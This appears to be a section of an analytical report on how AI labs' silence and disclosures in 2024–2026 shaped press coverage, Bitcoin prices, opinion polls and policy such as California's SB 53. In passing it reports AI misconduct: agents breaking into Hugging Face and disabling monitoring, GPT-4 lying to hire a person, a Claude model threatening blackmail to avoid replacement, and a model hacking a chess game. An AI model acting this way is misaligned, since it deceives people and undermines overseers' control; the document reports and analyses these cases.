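On Wednesday, December 2, after the RSA rumor had apparently died out, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported to it privately. The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said jointly that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for faster upgrades, but nobody said which cryptography was weak. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) and *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the NSA's announcement for specialist readers.

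People started guessing within hours. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had been briefed. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) collects his posts from that night. He called the matter "a big deal" and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main methods of protecting internet traffic. When someone asked whether RSA-2048 had been cracked, he replied that there were worse things, and later deleted the reply. By about two in the morning, he wrote, "We're not doomed".

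Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the wording of the NSA's advice that common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Critics replied that the NSA had dropped one of those curves from its own list years earlier, so its advice needn't mean anything new. Disclosure theory expects attentive readers to make this sort of inference, but these readers had only a few sentences of official prose and couldn't check their conclusions.

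VPNLab's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on fears that AI will break its cryptography* (2026) reports that on Thursday Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. By Saturday the Financial Times had reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048. Torpey also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic curves. Labs seldom announce this kind of safety decision, and this one came out during a scare, when it could easily look like confirmation of the fears.

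In a joint statement on Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and had nothing to do with Monday's papers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. They still didn't name an algorithm. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that people didn't need to hoard food. Parekh notes that the same weekend, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service warned of "unprecedented danger" from AI and advised people to stock up on the basics.

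Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, thinks it came too late, because technology executives and influencers had already filled an "information vacuum" with alarming interpretations. She compares the episode with an October scare over flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Those flaws proved much harder to exploit than early warnings had suggested. She worries that fewer people will believe the next warning, even if the threat is as bad as it sounds.

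If that happens, silence could raise perceived risk for a week but then lower it for years. December's warning doesn't quite fit the fable, though, because the PHP scare was largely a false alarm, while the labs really had found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on. By Wednesday, it was clear that Monday's anticlimax didn't mean the talk about encryption was all hype.

### What the press made of each case

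| Case | What the lab disclosed | What it withheld | Delay | Main reading in the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Its abilities and the fear of misuse | The full model | Nine months | Too dangerous to release, or a stunt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | The model | The safety report | Three weeks, then a thin card | Google had broken its promises |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | The model | A system card | No card; some scores after a month | OpenAI was lowering its standards |
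| Grok 4, 2025 | The model | The safety report | Six weeks | xAI was reckless |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The danger and a long system card | General access and details of unfixed flaws | None for the danger; flaws to follow once fixed | A serious hacking threat, or marketing |
| OpenAI agents' break-in, July 2026 | The break-in and, through METR, its scale | Some details, including access to OpenAI's own computers | METR's account in August, more by November | Loss of control, or bad supervision |
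| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Its length and purpose | Details of misbehavior in unreleased models | None | A contest between labs |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | The pause | A full explanation | Days for the pause, until November for the explanation | Agents had probed government websites |
| Anthropic's encryption papers, November 2026 | The full results | Their subject, until publication | About two weeks of rumors | A looming disaster, then an anticlimax |
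| Joint encryption statement, December 2026 | That weaknesses existed and weren't an immediate threat | Algorithms, methods and dates of discovery | Three days after the official warnings | Calming, but late and confusing |

The last column reflects prominent articles, not a count. Researchers have analyzed AI news systematically, but for other purposes. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined 30 years of New York Times coverage and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worry about losing control of AI had grown in the later years. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither sorted articles by how much a company had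 disclosed.

With that caution, the frightening interpretations appeared mostly in cases where someone had announced or hinted at a danger. When a report was simply missing, people mostly complained about the company. This may be because labs talk about danger mainly when there is some, in which case the coverage reflects the facts rather than how the labs disclosed them. The November papers are the exception, because their coverage was alarming even though the facts were mild.

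Someone could test this by having coders who don't know the study's purpose check a few hundred articles on each launch for mentions of catastrophe and of dishonesty. The sample should include ordinary launches that came with a full safety report on the first day, because the only launch in the table with a long report that early is Mythos Preview, which was not an ordinary launch.

### Why Bitcoin fell

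Bitcoin's price seems to reflect how much fear the silence caused. According to Torpey, it was about $59,300 soon after Prince posted and around $50,900 by Thursday morning, and the whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Early on Saturday, Bitcoin fell below $41,000, about half its level on November 4, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

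That comparison implies a price of roughly $82,000 in early November. Bitcoin had already lost about $23,000 before Prince posted, more than half of the total fall of $41,000. The rumors may explain some of that earlier loss, but the official warnings can't explain much of it because they had come out only that day.

Reporters gave different causes for Thursday's drop in Bitcoin. Torpey's headline names Prince, while BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) cites the security agencies. Neither attributes the drop to silence. Torpey adds that four Bitcoin wallets, untouched since around 2010, moved their coins to new addresses at about the same time. He also says that forced sales of more than $2 billion by traders who had borrowed to invest probably deepened the fall.

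Disclosure would not have solved another problem for Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to authorize transactions and could take a long time to replace them because no company is in charge of it. Standard Chartered gave this as a reason to halve its forecast for 2027. Bitcoin's price might have fallen further and faster if the labs had named elliptic curves on Wednesday, or recovered within the hour if they had ruled them out. The effect of their silence on Bitcoin therefore depends on whether elliptic curves are affected, which the labs haven't disclosed.

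This is also why the news that RSA-2048 was intact could comfort a bank that uses RSA but needn't have comforted anyone who owned Bitcoin. Suppose an investor thinks exactly one method is affected and gives RSA a 50 percent chance of being the one, elliptic curves 40 percent and everything else 10 percent. If she takes the news to mean that it isn't RSA, her estimate for elliptic curves rises to 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. She would be reading too much into the report, since a method can have a weakness without being broken.

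Bitcoin's price reached its low on Saturday, some hours before the joint statement. On Monday, December 7, *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the statement had seemingly done little to stop the losses, but it gave a price of around $46,500, about 14 percent above the low. ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026) still reported a drop of 25 percent over five days. Prices often bounce after a steep fall, so not much of the recovery can be credited to the statement.

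Even a clear link between the silence and the price would be weak evidence of how investors perceive catastrophic risk. An investor who thinks the encryption story is nonsense still has good reason to sell if she expects others to believe it.

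## Opinion polls: concern, trust and demands for openness

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent were not. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

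None of these polls included a question about AI labs' silence. They record what people believed while labs were publishing some of their safety deliberations and withholding the rest.

### Several ways to ask about extinction

The share of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll that asked how large the risk was. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument that asked whether extinction was likely. The pollster YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth", first in a very large poll in April 2023 and again that November (YouGov, 2023). In March 2026, it asked a similar question about "a technology"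 in general.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Adults | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument (Jain) | May 29 to June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
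| Politico (The Express Tribune) | September 13 to 15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | Adults | Concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% |

Politico's 63 percent combines the 37 percent of respondents who called the risk "significant" or "almost certain" with the 26 percent who called it "moderate", many of whom would presumably not have called extinction likely. The June and September figures therefore don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer. Quinnipiac's 73 percent also can't be compared with March's 41 percent, because the March question didn't mention AI.

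Questions about concern also mix how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be, as a commenter pointed out under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two people may both put the chance at 2 percent, but one is very concerned because everyone would die, and the other is less concerned because 2 percent seems small. If a lab's disclosure made more people concerned, the poll couldn't show whether they now thought a catastrophe was more likely.

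People can also think extinction is likely without giving it much attention. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain's headline was that many voters don't care, while Landymore (2026) covered the Politico poll, from three months later, under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

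Jain adds that 25 percent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI as a priority. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction was likely and did list AI, or a third of the 6 percent who listed it. Voters who listed AI were therefore only slightly more likely than other voters to expect extinction, though this estimate is rough because the percentages are small and rounded.

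*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Many of those who answered "too fast" may be afraid of losing their jobs, a fear that would have little to do with labs hiding their safety tests. The article quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate.

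The dangers to humanity that labs test for most secretly may not be the ones people fear most. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. If a lab published an alarming result about misalignment, the second number might change more than the first.

### Distrusted companies, believed warnings

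Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 3 percent had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had little, and 45 percent had none.

Older figures suggest that this distrust predates the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024.

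Between those two polls, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released models without a safety report, and the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40 to 48 percent. The missing reports had no visible effect on confidence. Few people probably noticed them, since mostly the technology press covered them, but gains in confidence for other reasons may also have masked a small loss.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30. The question covers all businesses that use AI, so a young person who thinks an employer's software rejected her job application could answer "not at all" without having any opinion of OpenAI.

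Pollsters also rarely specify what people are trusting a company to do. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from November 13, asks about leaders of major AI companies "in general". Respondents who give low ratings might doubt the leaders' honesty about safety, their competence or their intentions toward workers. An earlier CBS News poll gives some reason to suspect the last, because big majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and to replace people.

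Yet people who distrust a company may still think its warnings are sincere. About half of the respondents in the Politico poll said that AI leaders who warn about the end of humanity believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Only 24 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted these leaders. If both polls are accurate, at least a quarter of Americans do not trust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere.

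This combination is reasonable. A company has an interest in calling its product safe, so listeners may discount that claim and give more weight to an admission that the product could kill them. The 26 percent would object that the admission also helps sell the product. If many people reason this way, an alarming result published by a lab will raise perceived risk more than an equally strong reassuring result will lower it. Silence about good news would then increase worry less than silence about bad news reduces it.

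Believing that a speaker is sincere isn't the same as believing that she is right, though, and the Politico question covered only sincerity.

### The demand for transparency

Pollsters have come closest to asking about silence in a question from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In March, 76 percent of adults said that businesses were not "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI", and 12 percent said that they were.

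This question covers businesses that use AI, such as a bank that judges loan applications with it, a shop that doesn't tell customers they are talking to a chatbot, or a newspaper that publishes machine-written articles. It isn't about AI labs' safety work. Someone could want all of these uses labeled and still be satisfied with labs' safety reports, or never have wondered whether labs publish their test results.

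The answers had hardly changed since April 2025, when 73 percent said businesses weren't transparent enough. Fewer people were undecided in 2026, and among those with an opinion the share rose only from 85 to 86 percent. But other attitudes changed a good deal over the same 11 months:

| Answer to Quinnipiac | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses aren't transparent enough about their use of AI | 73% | 76% | +3 |
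| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |

Growing annoyance about secrecy therefore probably doesn't explain the growing pessimism. Fear for jobs is a more likely explanation, since it rose by about as much as pessimism did. But these are national totals, so they don't show whether the same people became both more pessimistic and more afraid for jobs.

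Public demand for safety rules is even stronger. In September, 86 percent of adults told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. But a law could satisfy these people without making labs any more open. An independent inspector could examine a lab's tests, tell the lab to fix a problem and keep the findings confidential, much as a California agency keeps incident reports confidential. The public might then trust the labs more without learning anything new about their safety deliberations.

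### Opinion before and after the summer of 2026

If labs' disclosures frightened people, answers to the same poll question should differ before and after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Few polls allow this comparison, and Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that most surveys of AI attitudes cover only one point in time.

Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life is one that pollsters repeated across the summer. The share who expected more harm than good was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September, so it didn't rise despite the break-in, the two pauses and the warnings from AI leaders. Random sampling can hide a small increase, and the 95 percent margin of error for a change between two polls is roughly

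1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p is the share giving the answer in each poll and n is the number of people. With 1,000 people in each poll, an illustrative number, the margin would be 4.4 points. The true change could then have been anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the real margin somewhat wider, but a jump of 10 points would almost certainly have been visible.

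People's fear of catastrophe may still have changed. A woman may come to believe that a rogue AI could kill everyone in 2035 and still find AI helpful for doing her taxes. The question concerns daily life, and the summer's disclosures gave people little new reason to think that AI would harm it.

YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is much closer to the subject. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared the latest answers with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

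Some of the increase may predate the break-in. In 2025, YouGov had already reported that concern about extinction had risen since March of that year. A comparison between 2023 and 2026 can't show how much of the increase happened after July.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is more informative, because both groups lived through the same disclosures and silences. If the disclosures or silences had frightened people in general, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they missed the news or interpreted it differently. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, and his supporters may have followed his lead. People can also change their political labels over three years, so the conservatives of 2023 and 2026 aren't all the same people.

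The size of this political gap varies with the question. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". YouGov asked about AI's risks in general, so the wider gap may partly reflect worries other than extinction. Landymore notes that the Politico respondents who were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

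### Why the wording has to be identical

Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of Americans said in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders described in October, 64 percent said it was developing too fast. Reading these similar figures as a sign that opinion had not changed could be misleading, because the polls asked different questions.

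But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. In the AP-NORC poll, the three answers about speed add up to 99 percent, so almost everyone chose one of them. If we exclude Pew's unsure respondents, 75 percent of the rest said "too quickly" in February, and the October figure looks like a fall of about 10 points. The two polls are therefore consistent with either steady or falling concern, depending on how the unsure respondents would have answered if pressed.

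Small changes to a poll also affect its results when the same firm runs it. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, it asked another sample a similar question, and 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. The total must have been lower than 71 percent, though no major AI incident in May explains why concern would have fallen.

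The number of answers a poll offers also affects its results. In the Politico poll, 48 percent said that AI was good enough and that companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many of the people who supported a pause in the Politico poll might have preferred a slowdown if it had been an option. Similarly, only 39 percent in Gallup's poll think AI does more harm than good, probably because respondents can also say that it does equal amounts of each, as 52 percent do.

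Some existing polls offer good baselines for later comparisons. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions about AI from about 1,300 adults in February and March and a similar number in June and July. The second survey came too early to measure any effect of the August and September disclosures, but a third could. Pew Research Center (2026) also surveyed adults from June 22 to 28, before the July break-in.

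### Does distrust make people want regulation?

Surveys only partly support the idea that people who distrust AI companies are more afraid of AI, and that frightened people want more regulation. If both were true and silence reduced trust, silence would lead to stricter laws even if nobody noticed any new danger.

A 2026 study in seven countries found that people's trust in technology firms did not predict their support for regulation. Quinnipiac's September results were consistent with this. In that poll, 24 percent of adults trusted AI leaders a lot or some, and only 9 percent opposed independent safety standards. Even if every opponent trusted AI leaders, most of the people who trusted those leaders did not oppose the standards.

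A quarter of adults weren't concerned about AI threatening human survival, but at most 9 percent of all adults could have been both unconcerned and opposed to the standards. So silence that lowered perceived catastrophic risk might do little to weaken public support for safety rules. Support for a pause seems to depend more on perceived risk, since Harris voters were more worried than Trump voters and more likely to favor a pause (58 percent compared with 44 percent). Still, at least 16 percent of Trump voters saw a moderate or greater risk of human destruction but did not choose a pause.

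Gottfried and colleagues report that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Some people who fear AI may want tougher rules while doubting that officials could enforce them. In the earlier CBS poll, the two thirds of Americans who thought government policy wouldn't ensure appropriate use of AI were especially likely to believe that AI would eliminate jobs.

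A link like this doesn't show what causes what. People who expect to lose their jobs may blame the government for not protecting them, people who distrust the government may expect every change to go badly, or a third factor, such as party loyalty, may explain both. The same uncertainty would apply to any survey that found more fear of catastrophe among people who distrust AI labs. Distrust could cause the fear, or the fear could cause distrust, since a person who believes that labs are building something deadly has a good reason to distrust them.

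### Why polls can't isolate the effect of silence

The Politico poll's result could have several explanations. Its interviews ran from September 13 to 15. In the days before, according to Landymore, a researcher had left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive had called on US companies to cooperate on slowing down. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. The July break-in had also been in the news for two months.

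In most of these cases, somebody spoke. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise followed a week of public warnings. As with September's press coverage, silence is unlikely to be the main cause, though the warnings may have made people wonder what else the companies knew.

A pollster could try to separate the two by comparing people who had heard that a lab refused to publish a report with people who hadn't. The comparison would be badly skewed, because people who hear about such things are unusual. Suppose the refusal frightened nobody, and that 200 of 1,000 adults follow AI news closely. Of those 200, 60 percent fear a catastrophe and half have heard about the refusal. Of the other 800, 30 percent fear a catastrophe and 5 percent have heard about the refusal.

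Then 140 people have heard about the refusal, and 72 of them (51 percent) fear a catastrophe, compared with 288 (33 percent) of the 860 who haven't heard about it. The poll would show an 18-point gap even though the refusal had no effect. Asking how closely people follow the news would reduce the problem, but people who notice missing reports also differ in other ways that a short questionnaire won't capture.

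A national poll could just as easily miss a real effect, because only people who hear that a lab withheld a report can react to it. If 5 percent of adults noticed the refusal and an extra fifth of them became worried as a result, the national figure would rise by only 1 point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, pollsters would need to survey about 39,000 people before the refusal and another 39,000 afterward. Most of the 2026 polls surveyed between 1,000 and 5,000. A poll as large as Anthropic's, which reached about 52,000 people, would be big enough if the company asked the same question before and after the refusal.

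The silence deprives the other 95 percent of facts that might have changed their minds, even though they can't react to the silence itself. Polls can't measure what these people would have thought if the lab had published.

Sudden disclosures provide the best evidence of what people would think if they knew about labs' unpublished findings. If a lab publishes a finding while a poll is under way, researchers can compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. If the second group perceives more risk, that would suggest people had been less worried than they would have been if the lab had published earlier.

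The Politico poll narrowly missed such an opportunity, because its interviews ended on September 15, the day before OpenAI disclosed its six incidents. Even with a few more days of interviews, researchers would have had to check that people who answered late didn't differ from those who answered early, and that no other alarming news came out then. They would also have been measuring the reaction to a late disclosure, so anger about the delay might have added to any fear of what the models had done.

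## What policymakers inferred and did

Policymakers often explain their reasoning in letters to companies, committee reports and court filings. These documents show how they interpreted a lab's silence, or at least what they were willing to put in writing. A senator may publish a letter mainly to get attention, and an attorney general has to describe a company's conduct in terms a court can act on.

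### Who sees more than the public

Some officials learn things that labs don't publish. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses in cryptography to the US government before announcing them. Britain's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview, and in August 2024 its American counterpart signed agreements with both companies for access to new models before release. Attorneys general can order a company to hand over documents.

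Most legislators can only ask AI companies for information. Staff for Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, requested records from OpenAI on July 19 and July 29, 2024. On August 1, Grassley (2024) followed up with a public letter that gave the company two weeks to answer.

State legislators also rely on lobbyists and on their own staff, who may have little time. California's main law on AI safety disclosure, SB 53, reached its final form on September 5, 2025. An Assembly committee considered it on September 11, and the Senate approved it two days later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill, and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed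 it. Lobbyists know more than most legislators, but like the salesman in Milgrom's model, they choose which facts to pass on. Legislators in a small state with few staff have even less information, though they can read whatever California requires labs to publish.

Better access to private information doesn't reliably make officials more worried. After hearing privately about the weaknesses in cryptography, the NSA urged faster upgrades but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. President Trump, who can get briefings that voters can't, called fears about AI overblown. If the secrecy heuristic applies to officials, they may give a confidential report more credit than it deserves.

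### Hidden dangers, missing evidence and broken promises

A policymaker who objects to a lab's silence may believe that the lab is hiding a danger, that outsiders can't judge how dangerous its models are, or that the lab broke a promise to publish something. Only the first belief implies that the withheld facts are alarming. A legislator who can't judge a model may still think it is probably safe, and one who complains about a broken promise may not be thinking about the model at all.

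Five US senators sent Sam Altman a letter with 12 questions on July 22, 2024, after press reports about OpenAI's safety testing and its contracts with staff (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honor its pledge to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research, citing a Fortune report that it never had. They also asked whether independent experts could test models before release, and whether the company would give US agencies its next model to test. Only a few questions were about undisclosed problems, such as what "patterns of misuse and safety risks" OpenAI had observed after releasing its models.

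The senators did not mention extinction or catastrophe in their letter. They wrote that it was "important that the public can trust in the safety and security" of OpenAI's systems. Brian Schatz, who led the effort, may have been more worried than the letter suggests, since a press release from his office that week quotes him saying AI "carries immense risk". But he too asked companies to follow through on their safety commitments.

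OpenAI replied partly with a vague reassurance. According to NDTV, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the senators that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" and would keep its computing pledge.

On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman another letter. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) quotes their complaint of a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions". They wanted information to decide whether the federal government needed to intervene. They came closer than the five senators to describing a catastrophe. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) reports their concern that AI models could destabilize public safety and national security. But they cited this danger as a reason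 to get answers and did not accuse OpenAI of finding something terrible.

Grassley's letter concerned OpenAI's contracts, which he feared were "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". He cited Washington Post reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o. But he pointed out that he had been criticizing restrictive contracts for more than a decade, including at federal agencies, so he would probably have objected to OpenAI's even if the company didn't work on AI.

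In May 2025 Grassley and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to protect AI workers who report dangers or lawbreaking. California's SB 53, which is already law, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before SB 53 passed. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They have no comparable protection under the law for talking to a newspaper, so officials may learn of a danger without the public hearing about it.

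### The British letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, British legislators' main complaint was that Google had broken the safety commitments it signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the legislators signed, called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It also objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

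The institute is part of the British government, so ministers could presumably find out whether it had tested Gemini. Legislators whose job includes holding those ministers to account asked an American company instead. A lab can seem secretive to legislators even when it is open with their government's experts.

The letter cites leading researchers who put the chance that advanced AI could cause extinction at 10 percent or more. The signatories used these estimates to show why the promise mattered, and did not suggest that Google's missing report contained anything similar. They asked for a clear definition of deployment, a timetable for future safety reports, and the names of outside testers.

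The letter is weak evidence of what British legislators in general believed. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, published it, and the group's volunteers emailed their representatives asking them to sign. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported 60 signatories, and the list later reached 63. Only 14 were members of the House of Commons, about 2 percent of its 650 seats. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other members of Parliament may have disagreed with the letter or not read the email.

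### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went much further than the letter writers. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, 2026, and sued it on November 16 over the break-in at Hugging Face. In the press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's office (2026) alleged that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public".

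Bonta did accuse OpenAI of concealment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the public had not heard about roughly two thirds of the incidents, which officials learned of because they could demand an answer.

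The two counts may not be strictly comparable, since a company might define an incident more broadly for investigators than for its website. OpenAI may also have been preparing to publish some of the undisclosed incidents. The gap doesn't show how serious those incidents were, and reading about 50 minor failures might reassure someone who had imagined a few serious ones.

Bonta had a subpoena and had seen more than the public, but he too said he didn't know how large the danger was. He called the risk of future harm "unknown" and blamed OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he nevertheless thought the July attack was "entirely foreseeable".

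As evidence, Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major lab had identified, and described its response to the break-in as extensive and transparent. Other labs may conclude from the case that publishing less is safer, but that would be a risky lesson to draw because the case against OpenAI also includes incidents it didn't publish.

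The wording of the lawsuit partly reflects California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A lawyer suing under that law has good reason to allege deception, regardless of how much he fears AI. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and to fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. The total would be small unless the court counts many violations.

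Other states have accused OpenAI of false reassurance without mentioning catastrophic risk. The Florida Attorney General's office claims in its lawsuit that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, but the harms it describes are self-harm, violence and addiction.

### What lawmakers believed when they passed SB 53

The fullest record of what legislators thought about AI labs' silence comes from SB 53, which grew out of a policy report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had commissioned from academics and other experts. The experts compared AI labs to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. They used the comparison to argue that policymakers need access to what labs know, since labs have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", rather than to suggest that labs are hiding a deadly secret.

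The legislature left tobacco out of the law. In its official findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it wrote that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop it carefully, that not all developers report enough to protect the public, and that access to information would significantly increase public trust in AI. Lawmakers therefore justified the disclosure rules mainly by saying that outsiders couldn't judge the danger. The vaccine experiments by Petersen and colleagues make the prediction about trust plausible, but lawmakers had no direct evidence for it from AI labs.

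The committee took two of the alarming examples in its analysis from system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. In one test, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and claimed to have poor eyesight. In the other, a Claude model that was about to be replaced indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. The committee took two more examples from outside research, including one in which a model that was losing at chess tried to cheat by hacking its opponent.

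If the labs had kept these results private, legislators would have had less reason to worry about losing control of AI. This is some of the best evidence that silence reduces policymakers' concern, although the committee did not present the tests as proof of a coming disaster. It noted that experts disagreed considerably about rogue AI, partly because the evidence was still limited.

The committee argued that model cards vary so much in detail that they can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. A lab that reports its failures can presumably look worse than one that says nothing.

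"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning in SB 53 than in polls about human survival. In the law, it covers a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, if an AI model helps make certain weapons, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A legislator could have voted for the bill because she feared a large cyberattack, even if she thought the idea of human extinction was absurd.

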